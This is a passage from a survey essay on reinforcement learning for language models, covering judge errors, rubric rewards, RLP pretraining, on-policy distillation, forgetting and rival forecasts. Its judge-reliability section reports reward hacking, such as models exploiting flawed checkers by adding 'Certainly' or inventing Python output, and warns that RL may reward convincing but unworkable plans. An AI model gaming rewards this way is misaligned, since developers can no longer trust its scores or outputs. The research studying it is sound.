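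The conclusion is narrower than the title. The team picked out Gemma after seeing the results, and training with a very weak judge left their smallest model worse than before. The frontier models graded with the same rubrics as the training judges, so the comparison could not reveal a fault in the rubrics. Agreement with the frontier models also did not reliably predict how well a judge would work in training. Gemma and Qwen3 8B agreed with them about equally well on the harder health questions, but Gemma was among the best judges, while the model trained with Qwen3 8B as its judge ended up below its starting score.

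Two judges can make equally many mistakes and have opposite effects because some mistakes are random and others are exploitable. Suppose a judge wrongly passes a fifth of bad answers and wrongly fails a fifth of good ones, with no pattern. A good answer then earns 0.8 on average and a bad one 0.2. Good answers still earn more, so training moves in the right direction, only more slowly. The difference between the two averages is

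$$J = 1 - \text{(share of bad answers passed)} - \text{(share of good answers failed)}$$

which is 0.6 here and 1 for a perfect judge. If J is zero, the reward contains no information, and if it is negative, the model learns to give bad answers.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a test of this on programming problems. The model's best score was 0.892 with a 5% error rate in each direction, still 0.869 with 30%, and 0.781 with 50%, where J is zero. Most of these figures come from one run each, so small differences mean little.

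A judge's error is exploitable if it depends on something the model can control. If a judge passes every answer that begins with "Certainly", the model can earn full marks by starting that way, and more training makes the problem worse. Once every answer in a group begins with "Certainly", they all earn the same reward, and the model learns nothing more from them because GRPO relies on differences in reward within a group.

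Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) produced this effect deliberately in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by training models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 with errors built into the checker. Random errors of moderate size delayed learning but hardly changed the final result. *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026), gives the final scores for the exploitable errors. With an accurate checker, the model solved 85.6% of the sums. When the checker also passed anything containing "Certainly", which a model can add while still doing the sum, progress stalled at 64.3%. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, because the model learned to write something that looked like a Python program and invent its output instead of doing the calculation.

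The error rate at the start of training is a poor predictor of later failures, since a trick can be very rare until training reinforces it. Gupta and Joshi describe a model that was trained against a flawed judge and ended up writing only "Thought Process:" in 94% of its outputs.

This may explain why Plesner and colleagues found cheap judges adequate while Mahmoud and colleagues found one harmful. Plesner's team did not test for exploitable errors, and their runs lasted about 100 steps. In the Scale AI experiment, the damage to the HealthBench score appeared only after step 200, so a cheap judge may be good enough for a short run but not for a long one.

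Developers can also give the judge less to decide. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, did this at Huawei for questions about images. If a criterion has a definite answer, such as the time on a clock, a language model only copies the stated time out of the response, and a program compares it with the correct one. The language model never sees the correct time, so it can't fill it in by mistake. An answer that fails any essential criterion gets no reward, which would reduce Answer B's reward in the calf example from 0.51 to 0. Across three training datasets, this method scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher on average than checking only the final answer. Criteria without a definite answer, such as tone, still need a judge.

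### Judging is easier than producing

Many people can tell which of two stories is better without being able to write either. If language models can also judge writing better than they produce it, they can supply their own rewards. Motwani and colleagues tested this by having Qwen models write several stories for the same prompt, compare them in pairs and pick the best. GPT-5.2 rated the chosen story above a single attempt more than half the time. The benefit grew with the number of stories and was larger for the 8-billion-parameter model than for the 4-billion-parameter one.

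They then used the gap for training. The model writes eight stories, and a frozen copy of the original model compares every pair on one criterion, such as the plot. A story that beats five of the other seven earns a reward of 5/7. Comparing stories keeps the reward useful even when all eight are good, whereas a judge that scored each story separately might give them all full marks.

The team adds a new criterion every 100 steps and gives it half the total weight. They chose this interval after training models on one criterion at a time. The stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked at around step 100 and then fell. Changing the target lets the model learn from each criterion without overdoing it.

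Three professional annotators preferred stories from the trained 4-billion-parameter model to stories from the original model 70.5% of the time. On FictionBench, a writing test judged by GPT-5.2, the trained model beat the original 73.9% of the time, compared with 57.5% for a model trained on a fixed rubric. The trained model was still improving after 1,000 steps, while the fixed-rubric model levelled off within a few hundred. On HealthBench, a medical test, the new method gained 14.6%, compared with 13.5% for rubrics written for each question, a much smaller advantage.

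The human verdict makes this unusually strong evidence that RL can improve writing. But the annotators did not compare the new method with the fixed rubric, so the evidence for changing the criteria comes only from AI judges. The improvement is also probably limited, because the frozen copy can't reward a quality it can't detect. The trained model won only 27.9% of comparisons with a 14-billion-parameter model without this training, up from 1.8% before training.

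Rezaei and colleagues found that models scored 31 to 46 points higher with the rubric in the prompt, so the models could already write much better answers by the rubric's standard when told what to include. The team trained a model that wasn't given the rubric to match the token probabilities of a frozen copy that had it in the prompt, a form of on-policy distillation. This improved scores by an average of 6.1 points in medicine and 4.9 in science, compared with 5.9 and 4.5 for RL with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

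The RL runs needed about a million calls to the judge for medicine alone, while the distillation needed none. With a stronger judge, RL did better than distillation in some settings. Training on open-ended tasks may still spread further than RL, because a developer with a good rubric can sometimes use it to train a model without a reward.

### Where rewards are still unreliable

RL now works well enough to be useful on questions where an expert can list what a good answer contains and a judge can read answers and check them against that list. These include many questions about health, law and finance, though the scores probably overstate the improvement. It also works on short fiction, where comparing two attempts is easier than describing a perfect one.

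Grading with a rubric is less reliable when the main danger is a mistake the rubric's writers did not anticipate. A confident false statement in a long medical answer may go unpenalised in training and harm the patient. Taste is also difficult to grade because readers disagree. Motwani and colleagues cite research in which even expert readers of creative writing agreed only moderately, so a single reward has to reflect some readers' tastes more than others'.

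The hardest tasks are those whose results take months to appear, such as running a company or choosing a research programme. A judge can score how convincing a plan sounds but not whether it will succeed, so RL could train a model to write convincing plans even if they would not work. Motwani and colleagues suggest rewarding long projects in stages, for example by judging the sources for a research report before its conclusions, but they have not yet tried it. Gupta and Joshi found that researchers had checked the graders used for long agent tasks but had not studied how the graders' errors affect training. Of the 46 studies in their review that trained a model, 44 used Qwen, and few trained models with more than 32 billion parameters. The published evidence may therefore lag behind what the largest companies can do.

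## Rewards in pretraining and teachers in RL, 2025–2026

Most developers still pretrain a model by prediction and add RL afterwards. Since 2025, researchers have combined the two more closely. Some reward a model as it trains on ordinary text. Others train a model on its own attempts, as RL does, but replace the single score at the end with a teacher's feedback on every token. Both approaches are meant to get more information from each attempt.

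### Rewarding thoughts that improve a prediction

Most web pages contain no question with a checkable answer, but they all have a next token. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, used that token as the basis of a reward. In their method, reinforcement learning pretraining (RLP), the model reads the start of a passage, writes a chain of thought and then predicts the next token. The reward for a thought c is

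$$r(c) = \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c) - \log \bar{p}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where x_t is the true next token and x_{<t} is the text before it. The model in training, p_θ, predicts with the help of the thought. The comparison model, p̄, is a slowly updated copy that predicts without one.

Suppose the next word in a passage about how plants make food is "sunlight", and the copy gives that word a probability of 20%. A thought about where plants get their energy raises the probability to 60% and gets a reward of log(0.6/0.2), or about 1.10. A thought about soil lowers it to 10% and gets a reward of about −0.69. The model writes several thoughts for the same token, and the algorithm makes the ones with higher rewards more likely, much as GRPO does.

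Even if every thought makes the prediction worse, the least harmful one becomes more likely. Hatamizadeh and colleagues give an example with four equally likely thoughts, with rewards of −0.8, −0.6, −0.5 and −0.3. One update raises the probability of the last thought from 25% to 29%, and the average reward improves slightly. Over many updates, such a thought can develop into a helpful one.

RLP uses RL to pursue the goal of supervised learning. Its reward, averaged over the texts, equals the amount by which the thought reduces cross-entropy loss. But the updates change only how the model writes its thoughts, and no separate step trains it to copy the true token.

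### What RLP added to two models

The team used mathematics and science tests to compare RLP with ordinary pretraining. They trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on another billion tokens of text with each method. For the 12-billion-parameter model, Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, they applied RLP to 250 million tokens after 19.8 trillion tokens of ordinary pretraining, and compared the result with a version pretrained on the full 20 trillion. They then gave both versions of each model the same supervised fine-tuning and RL.

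| Model and stage | Ordinary pretraining | RLP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters, before fine-tuning | 30.9 | 36.0 |
| 1.7 billion parameters, after fine-tuning and RL | 39.9 | 42.5 |
| 12 billion parameters, before fine-tuning | 42.8 | 61.3 |
| 12 billion parameters, after fine-tuning and RL | 65.3 | 68.1 |

Writing thoughts takes a lot of computing power, so comparing the smaller models on the same amount of text favours RLP. The team therefore ran another test with equal compute, in which RLP used 170 million tokens of text and ordinary pretraining used 6 billion. RLP raised the average from 34.2 to 43.4, while ordinary pretraining raised it to 38.0. This is good evidence that the extra compute does not explain the whole gain.

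Hatamizadeh and colleagues say that RLP's gains "compound" with later training, but the table shows its lead shrinking, from 5.2 points to 2.6 on the smaller model and from 18.5 to 2.8 on the larger one. Fine-tuning and RL probably teach some of the same things as RLP, such as the habit of reasoning before answering. The averages also count the science tests twice. Before fine-tuning, the smaller model scored 31.7 on mathematics alone with RLP and 30.8 with ordinary pretraining.

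RLP also depends on earlier pretraining, because the model must already be able to write useful thoughts. Those thoughts also have to be long enough. When the team limited them to 64 tokens, the average score fell to 11.5, far below the starting model's. The team rewarded only one randomly chosen token per document, and thinking before every token would take far more compute. RLP could therefore serve as a last stage of pretraining, but it does not replace pretraining.

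### Other rewards from ordinary text

An earlier method, reinforcement pre-training, rewarded the model only if it predicted the next token exactly. With equal compute, a model trained this way averaged 36.7 on the mathematics tests, compared with 46.0 for one trained with RLP. RLP's reward carries more information, since a thought that raises the right token's probability from 1% to 10% earns a reward even though the model would still usually guess wrong.

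In *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reward a model for predicting the next segment of a text instead of a single token. They report gains of 4.6% from using the method to continue pretraining Qwen3-8B-Base, and 3.4% after further training.

*From $P(y|x)$ to $P(y)$* (2026) criticises these methods because a mathematics problem has a definite answer, while a sentence can continue in many valid ways. If a passage continues "The sky is grey", for example, a good argument for "blue" loses reward. Ordinary pretraining has the same difficulty and deals with it by averaging over a huge number of texts. Doing this with RL takes more compute, because RL has to generate several thoughts each time.

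### How early RL begins to help

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) tested whether RL can begin before pretraining ends. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and saved copies along the way. They trained each copy on mathematics problems with RL, with SFT, or with SFT followed by RL.

RL helped after only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, raising accuracy on GSM8K's school maths problems from about 2% to 18%. From 10 billion tokens onwards, RL alone did about as well as SFT followed by RL, and better than SFT alone on accuracy with one attempt. The RL model saw no worked solutions, while the SFT model saw one per problem. Given all the solutions in the dataset, about 23 per problem, the SFT model overtook the RL model on accuracy with 8 or 32 attempts.

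The earliest results were unreliable. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026), a February blog post about the study, says the team ran RL four times on the early copies and reported the best run. Some runs did not improve the model at all, though their training rewards looked nearly identical to those of the successful runs. The model may have been learning superficial patterns that earned rewards in training but did not help on new problems.

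RL also did worse on the harder problems of the MATH collection, where it raised scores by 5 to 10 points but did not catch up with SFT. A 4-billion-parameter model started from a higher score but gained no more from RL than the small model did. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to the small model's pretraining worked much better than using the larger model, and RL then matched SFT. Even before this addition, the pretraining data were 20% mathematics, which is more than usual. So RL can start early, but only where the model has already learned enough about the subject through prediction.

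The study also provides evidence on whether RL creates abilities. RL applied directly to a pretrained copy raised accuracy with both one attempt and 32. After SFT, RL still raised accuracy with one attempt but slightly lowered it with 32. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the earlier SFT causes the narrowing other researchers have attributed to RL. That conclusion may be too strong, because some base models in the experiments by Yue and colleagues overtook their RL-trained versions only when given more than 32 attempts, so this study could have missed the effect.

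### A teacher for every token

In on-policy distillation, the model writes its own attempt, as in RL, and a teacher model then reads it. The score for each token is

$$A_t = \log \frac{q_t}{p_t}$$

where p_t is the probability the student gave to the t-th token it wrote, and q_t is the probability the teacher gives to the same token after the same text. If the student gave its token a probability of 40% and the teacher gives it 80%, the score is +0.69 and the token becomes more likely. If the teacher gives it only 4%, the score is −2.3 and the token becomes less likely. When the two models agree completely, every score is zero.

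Thinking Machines illustrates this with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student model treated it as arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The teacher's scores penalised the phrases that began the wrong line of reasoning but not the wrong final answer, because that answer followed from what the student had already written. A pass/fail reward would have lowered the probability of the whole attempt without locating the mistake.

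The method is also cheap to run. The teacher only has to read the student's text, which takes much less computing than writing its own, and it can score an attempt before the student has finished. Alibaba's Qwen team compared the method with RL on a small model that had already learned from a teacher's written answers. Thinking Machines reproduces the results:

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond (science) | GPU-hours |
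|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training on a teacher's answers | 55.0% | 55.6% | Not reported |
| The same, then RL | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation was more accurate with a tenth of the compute. Thinking Machines used a similar recipe to raise a model's AIME score from 60% to 70%, with an estimated 9 to 30 times less compute than further supervised training would have needed. That estimate extrapolates the supervised model's progress well beyond the end of its actual training run.

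As with the small models distilled from R1, these figures don't include training the teacher. In another experiment, Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base with RL for 70 steps, then used the result to teach a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy reached the same AIME score in fewer than 10 steps, and the company estimates that it used 50 to 100 times less compute overall. But the copy could learn this quickly only because the RL run had already produced its teacher.

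Thinking Machines suggests that RL uses most of its compute to search for good strategies, whereas distillation only has to pass on the strategy that RL found. If so, comparing the compute each uses is a little like comparing the effort of discovering a proof with the effort of teaching it.

### When the same model is its own teacher

A teacher can be the same model with extra information, rather than a bigger model. Cursor applied this idea by giving its coding agent, Composer 2.5, written hints about mistakes that barely affect the final reward. For example, the agent might call a tool that does not exist, receive the error "Tool not found", and still finish the job properly.

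Cursor corrects the mistake as follows:

1. It finds the turn in which the agent called the missing tool.
2. It inserts a short hint just before that turn, beginning "Reminder: Available tools…" and listing the real ones.
3. It runs the same model on the text with the hint and records the probability of each token.
4. It trains the model, without the hint, to move towards those probabilities for that turn only.

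For example, the agent might choose the missing tool 30% of the time without the hint and 1% of the time with it. Training lowers the 30% towards 1%, so that the agent learns to behave as though it had read the hint. The ordinary reward still applies to the whole attempt. Cursor also used this method to improve the model's coding style and how it communicates with users.

The method mixes supervision with RL. Cursor supplies the correction as a text hint rather than an example answer, and the agent supplies both the situation and the better response. The hint can work only if the model already knows how to follow it. For example, "use a faster algorithm" would teach little to a model that could not think of one. Cursor's announcement gives no separate figure for how much the hints improved Composer 2.5.

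Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, found that giving the teacher the solution to a whole problem made five Qwen3 and OLMo reasoning models worse on long chains of thought. This may be partly because a teacher that has seen the solution does not need to explore or check its work, so it is a poor example for a student that has not seen it. Cursor's hints may avoid this problem because each affects only one turn.

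### Stronger teachers that don't help

*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 all use on-policy distillation. It also found that a stronger teacher can fail to improve a student at all. A 7-billion-parameter teacher did not help a 1.5-billion-parameter student from the same family, which had been distilled from DeepSeek's R1. Another teacher, made by giving the student's own 1.5-billion-parameter starting model more RL, scored slightly lower than the larger teacher, but training with it closed over 80% of the gap between student and teacher.

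They then reversed the experiment, making the RL-trained model the student. Learning from its own earlier version erased everything it had gained from RL. Learning from the 7-billion-parameter model brought it down to about the same level, even though that teacher scored slightly higher than the student. So the method transfers a teacher's way of reasoning whether or not it is better for the student, and a teacher with a higher test score can still make the student worse.

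In two model families, student models learned much more from teachers that had received extra RL than from ordinary teachers. This fits the view that RL finds something new and distillation passes it to other models.

Long attempts are another weakness. Li and colleagues had the teacher take over partly written answers from the student. The teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's when it took over after 1,000 tokens, but only 2 points higher after 16,000. The teacher's judgement becomes less useful as the student goes further in its own direction, because the text is less familiar to the teacher. Training worked best with answers of up to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens and became unstable at 10,000 to 15,000. An agent's attempt can be many times longer, so training agents may still require a reward for the final result.

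### RL's Razor

Fine-tuning a model for a new task often damages its performance on old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much forgetting RL and SFT cause. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. They tried dozens of settings for each method so that poor tuning would not decide the result. Among models that did equally well on the new task, those trained with RL kept far more of their earlier abilities.

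Their explanation is that a task often has many good solutions, and RL finds one close to what the model already does. Suppose a model gives two correct answers probabilities of 30% and 10%, and wrong answers the remaining 60%. RL that rewards both correct answers equally can raise them in proportion, to 75% and 25%. If the SFT examples all use the less likely answer, SFT pushes it to 100%. Both models are now always right, but the KL divergence from the starting model, the measure of drift used in RLHF, is 0.92 after RL and 2.30 after SFT.

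The team found that drift on the new task predicted forgetting, accounting for 96% of the variation in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models. They also worked out which set of correct labels would change the small image model least. When they trained the model on those labels with SFT, it forgot even less than with RL. A model trained with SFT on an RL model's answers did as well as RL. So SFT can preserve old abilities if its examples are close to what the model would already do.

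### The reward or the model's own attempts?

RL differs from SFT both in using the model's own attempts and in penalising bad ones. To find out which matters for forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the science questions:

| | Learns only from correct answers | Also learns from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own current attempts | Little forgetting | Little forgetting (GRPO) |
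| Answers from another source | More forgetting (SFT) | More forgetting |

The source of the answers made the difference. The method in the top left samples answers from the model, discards the wrong ones and trains the model to imitate the rest, so each update is ordinary supervised learning. It still needs a checker to decide which answers to keep, and this selection steers the model towards the new task. Training on the model's own answers protects what it already knew.

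In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. Removing the KL penalty from RL made little difference in most of their tests, so the penalty does not explain why RL forgets less. Collecting correct answers from the starting model once and training on them was not enough, but SFT forgot much less when they collected new answers at the start of each pass through the data. A developer may therefore get much of the benefit without generating new answers at every step.

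How fresh the attempts must be seems to depend on the task. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) trained models to reason more briefly. Constant resampling shortened their answers without hurting accuracy. Training in seven rounds, each on a fixed dataset, shortened them less and hurt accuracy badly. Thinking Machines found that even training Qwen3-32B on its own unfiltered answers made it worse at following instructions. Its explanation is that the first few updates change the model slightly, so the stored answers then come from a different model.

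How much a model forgets may depend on where its training examples come from as well as how far it drifts from its starting point. In a small experiment in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), one SFT model and one model trained by on-policy distillation had drifted almost exactly the same distance, but the SFT model retained 83% of its earlier performance and the distilled model 95%. Shenfeld's team used a different measure of distance, so these results don't directly conflict with theirs.

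A model sometimes has to learn new facts as well as remember what it already knows. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and chat, using ordinary prediction. Its score on questions about the company rose from 18% to 36%, but its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. Thinking Machines then used the original Qwen3-8B as a teacher for on-policy distillation, which trained the model on its own attempts without any reward for a correct answer. The instruction-following score recovered to 83%, and the score on company questions rose further, to 41%.

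### What "RL or supervised" still means

Supervised learning and RL differ in who produces the training data, in what the feedback contains, and in whether an action changes what comes next. The newer methods combine these features so freely that the name of a method reveals little about it:

| Method | What the model writes | What judges it |
|---|---|---|
| RLP | A thought about a text | The text's true next token |
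| On-policy distillation | A whole attempt | Another model's probability for each token |
| Cursor's hints | One turn of a long attempt | The same model after reading a hint |
| SFT on the model's own correct answers | A whole attempt | A checker that discards wrong answers |
| RL with checkable answers | A whole attempt | A checker that scores every answer |

Bansal and colleagues combined RL and SFT in a single step by averaging an update from each. Among methods that used one worked solution per problem, this gave the best accuracy with 32 attempts. It also preserved the model's general abilities, while SFT alone lowered them by 5 to 8 points. Accuracy with one attempt was lower than with either method alone.

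Anyone making a forecast about RL therefore has to specify which feature they mean. One forecast is that models will increasingly train on their own attempts. The evidence for this is strong, because such training reduces forgetting and lets a model learn from its own mistakes, with or without a reward. Another forecast is that models will increasingly learn from the results of their actions, with no teacher to copy. This matters most at the frontier, where no stronger model exists. A teacher provides far more information per attempt than a pass or fail, but it tends to pull the student towards its own approach. A reward can favour a solution no teacher would have suggested.

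The distinction also affects how to read figures for RL's share of training. On-policy distillation can run on RL software with a one-line change, according to Thinking Machines, so a company might count it as RL even if nothing checked the model's answers. A company could also use RL to train one specialist model and then distil its skill into ten others. RL would account for little of the total compute, although all ten models would depend on a skill learned through RL.

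## Competing forecasts since 2025

The four main current forecasts of RL's future overlap, so more than one could turn out to be right. Many AI researchers expect developers to keep extending RL on language models to new kinds of work. Others think RL should remain a way to adjust models that have already learned by prediction. Richard Sutton and David Silver expect agents to learn mainly from their own experience. Yann LeCun thinks the missing part is a learned model of the world.

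### RL in ever more environments

In December 2025, Andrej Karpathy described RL with checkable rewards as the "de facto new major stage" of training language models (quoted in Willison, 2025). He observed that models trained this way across several environments develop strategies that look like reasoning. Transformer's 2026 survey of rival approaches, *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, credits this training with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use. Epoch AI also forecasts that RL compute will grow.

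The AI policy researcher Helen Toner said in a 2025 talk (Toner, *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI*) that researchers at AI companies see much of their job as finding methods that give good returns when scaled up. They thought reasoning training and agent training were still at an early stage. A product's users also generate data for training its next version. Like Gwern, Toner expects strong commercial incentives to build agents that can do long, complicated tasks with little review.

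This expectation would look weaker if more environments made models better only at the jobs those environments simulate. Developers would then have to pay for a separate environment for every occupation, and RL would stop spreading where an environment cost more than the work was worth. The evidence on whether gains carry over to other tasks is mixed so far, but RL on open-ended requests has transferred better than RL on mathematics.

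RL could become widely used even if skills learned on one task don't transfer to others. If firms spend $1 billion a year on a task, a $1 million environment for training AI to do it is cheap.

### Does paying for skills one by one mean general learners are distant?

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) takes this spending as a sign that AI companies don't expect a general learner soon. The companies buy environments to train models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. Patel argues that there is no point in training these skills in advance if models will soon learn them on the job, and that if they won't, artificial general intelligence (AGI) isn't near. He defines AGI as AI that could completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs.

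One of his examples is a biologist who has to judge whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel replies that each laboratory prepares its slides differently and that the next small task would need another training run, while a human assistant could learn both tasks without one. He makes a similar point about robots. People quickly learn to operate today's robots by remote control, so hardware is not the main obstacle. Yet developers still have to collect data from a thousand homes to teach robots to fold laundry.

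Patel considers two objections. The first is that companies need RL only to build an automated AI researcher, which will then work out how to make AI learn like a person. He doubts that a system without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that researchers have failed to solve for decades. He adds that an AI researcher doesn't need to make a consultant's PowerPoint slides, so companies that train models to do this must expect to need the skill. The second objection is that training a skill once is cheaper than having every copy of a model learn it separately. Patel accepts this for browsers and other common tools, but thinks most jobs depend heavily on company-specific knowledge.

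The argument from spending is weaker than the argument about jobs. A company might buy an environment that costs $1 million and brings in $3 million a year even if it expected a general learner in two years, because the environment would pay for itself in four months. The company may also be unsure when such a learner will arrive. Its purchases are therefore evidence of what it expects to sell soon, but little evidence of what it expects in 2030.

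A more direct reply is that broad enough training may itself produce a general learner. The best precedent is GPT-3, which could learn tasks from its prompt. Similarly, an agent that has practised with thousands of unfamiliar programs might become good at working out new ones. OpenAI hoped for this with Universe in 2016, when its agents could not yet read a screen.

To test this, researchers could train agents on 10, 100 and 1,000 kinds of work, then measure how much practice each needs to learn a job new to all of them. If the agents trained on more kinds of work need far less practice, buying environments one by one could lead to the general learner that Patel thinks is missing. A higher score on the first attempt would be weaker evidence, because the new job might resemble one from training.

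### RL as an adjustment to pretrained models

*Position: RL Should Be Used to Adjust Foundation Models, NOT Abused*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), objects to treating RL as the default way to create abilities in foundation models, which are broadly pretrained models such as language models. It argues that RL mainly makes a model more likely to do things it can already do, and rarely creates new reasoning abilities efficiently. It therefore recommends that developers begin with pretraining and "cold-start" supervision, which is training on worked examples before RL.

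The summary on the project's website, *Position* (2026), gives four questions to ask before using RL:

1. Are useful examples or other forms of supervision available?
2. Can the model already do the task some of the time?
3. Can the developers diagnose its failures?
4. Can they check success with a reliable signal?

Fixing bugs in a program with good tests usually meets all four conditions, while running a company fails at least the last. For tasks that don't meet them all, the paper recommends trying better examples, prompts or checkers before more RL.

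The paper also calls for "compute-accountable evaluation". Researchers who credit RL with an ability should report how many attempts they sampled, how they defined the reward, how they kept training stable, how often the checker failed, and which other abilities got worse. They should also compare RL with alternatives that use the same compute, and check whether the ability came from examples or pretraining data instead.

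Whether distillation takes less compute than RL can depend on whether the teacher's training is counted. In the Qwen team's comparison, on-policy distillation used 16,120 fewer GPU-hours than RL, not counting the teacher's training. If that training took more than 16,120 GPU-hours and the teacher was used for only one student, distillation would have taken more compute overall. If the teacher was used for a hundred students, each student's share of its training would be much smaller.

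The strongest evidence against the paper would be a model trained with RL from the start that beat one given examples first, at the same total cost. R1-Zero comes close to this. It scored higher on the AIME than R1 did just after R1 was fine-tuned on its first examples. Those examples came largely from R1-Zero, so RL supplied the examples that were supposed to come before it. In the paper's favour, R1-Zero's pretraining data already contained written reasoning, and R1-Zero made a poor assistant. The paper presents its advice as a default, so one successful exception would not refute it.

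### Agents that learn from their own experience

Silver and Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI is running out of human data that could improve a strong system. Human data also lacks the theorems and technologies that nobody has discovered yet. They argue that an agent needs data that improves as the agent does, which it can produce by acting. DeepMind's mathematics program AlphaProof, for example, began with about 100,000 proofs and generated 100 million more through RL.

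Silver and Sutton want agents to learn over months or years instead of starting afresh with every conversation. They also want "grounded" rewards, which measure what happened after an action. For a cake recipe, a grounded reward comes from someone who eats the cake, not from an expert who reads the recipe and predicts that it will taste good. Relying on the expert's prediction limits the agent to ideas the expert can recognise as good.

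For general use, Silver and Sutton suggest a neural network that turns a person's goal into a reward. If someone asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and number of steps, then change the combination if the person is unhappy with the results. This could correct faults the person notices, but a student might be satisfied with an agent that raised their exam scores by drilling past papers, even if they had learned little. Grounded rewards can also be slow to arrive. Silver and Sutton mention that drug trials take a long time however good the AI is, though they see this partly as a useful limit on how fast AI can improve itself.

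Sutton's main objection to language models is that their weights don't change while people use them. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 interview with Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed, Sutton says that skilled use of language is perhaps a quarter of intelligence. Sutton and Javed both rely on what they call the "big world hypothesis", the idea that the world is far more complex than any agent, not least because it contains other agents. Nobody can therefore teach an agent everything in advance, and it has to keep adapting to the part of the world it is in.

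They apply the same reasoning to synthetic data, which Sutton calls a "big mistake". Javed's example is a drone that navigates by sound, like a bat. Generating useful data for it would require someone who already understood the problem well, whereas a drone that learned from its own flights would not need such an expert. The interviewer objected that developers had trained self-driving cars largely in simulation with good results. Javed replied that engineers had to keep correcting the simulators, and that agents should learn their own simulators and correct them.

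Neither of them objects to pretraining. Javed says developers can do as much of it as they like, provided the model keeps learning afterwards. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a November 2025 essay, says some top StarCraft players suspected that AlphaStar's win rate levelled off because it had stopped learning while its opponents learned how to beat it. This is only an anecdote, but it shows why a fixed policy can lose ground against opponents who adapt.

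If developers built an agent that improved at one job for months with fixed weights, using notes and a long context, they would show that constant weight updates are unnecessary. Toner thought in 2025 that such systems did not yet work well. Another alternative is to update a shared model regularly, as Cursor does with Composer. Javed counts this as continual learning but considers it inefficient, because Cursor combines data from many users and one person can't easily teach the model something specific.

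### Oak Lab and Ineffable Intelligence

Sutton and Javed left the AI company Keen Technologies in July 2026 to found Oak Lab. According to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, Oak Lab's algorithms learn without storing or replaying data. By contrast, DeepMind's Atari agent stored its last million frames. In November, Oak Lab announced investment from Sequoia Capital, Radical Ventures and Amplify Partners. Nichols (2026) notes in *Richard Sutton’s Oak Lab receives investment from Radical Ventures, Sequoia Capital* that the amount is undisclosed.

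Its first problem is catastrophic forgetting, which is especially severe when a network learns from one new example at a time. Sutton's remedy gives every weight its own step size:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - \alpha_i\, g_i$$

Here w_i is a weight, g_i is its gradient for the latest example, and α_i is its step size, which the system also learns. Suppose an example gives two weights a gradient of 1, but one matters for grammar and the other only for a particular user's preferences. With a shared step size of 0.01, both change by 0.01. If the grammar weight instead has a step size of 0.0001 and the preference weight has one of 0.1, the grammar weight hardly changes and the preference weight changes a lot.

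Oak Lab also plans to use continual backprop, a method that keeps adding new units with random weights to a network as it trains. An ordinary network starts with random weights but gradually loses that variety, which makes it harder for the network to learn new things. Sutton hopes that combining the two ideas will make continual learning much better within a couple of years. Javed thinks developers would have to train a new foundation model from scratch to benefit, and expects the new approach to perform worse than existing ones at first.

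The company's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts, about as much power as a few light bulbs use. Javed thinks this could be possible in five to ten years. Sutton assumes that energy efficiency doubles every 18 months, which makes it about 10 times better after five years and 100 times better after ten. To reach the goal through better hardware alone, the agent would have to be able to run today on 200 watts to get there in five years, or on 2,000 watts to get there in ten.

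Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, has much more money and a different approach. It raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, and by September had hired six people with the title of cofounder (Kahn (2026), *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind, InstaDeep*). In June, it chose Google Cloud to supply computing power for what it calls "superlearners" (Adshead (2026), *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*). Transformer reports that the company has no product and probably won't have one for some time.

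Transformer describes Silver's aim as superintelligence that emerges from experience and play, without imitating human data. AlphaGo Zero is the best precedent for this, but AlphaStar, the StarCraft agent that three of his new cofounders worked on with him, did badly without human games to imitate first. The real world has even more possible actions than StarCraft, and not every task has an equally matched opponent. An agent that learned many unrelated skills from scratch at an affordable cost would be strong evidence that Silver is right.

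Other new companies are working on continual learning, including Sara Hooker's Adaption Labs and Jerry Tworek's Core Automation, as Fortune (2026) reported in February.

### A learned model of the world

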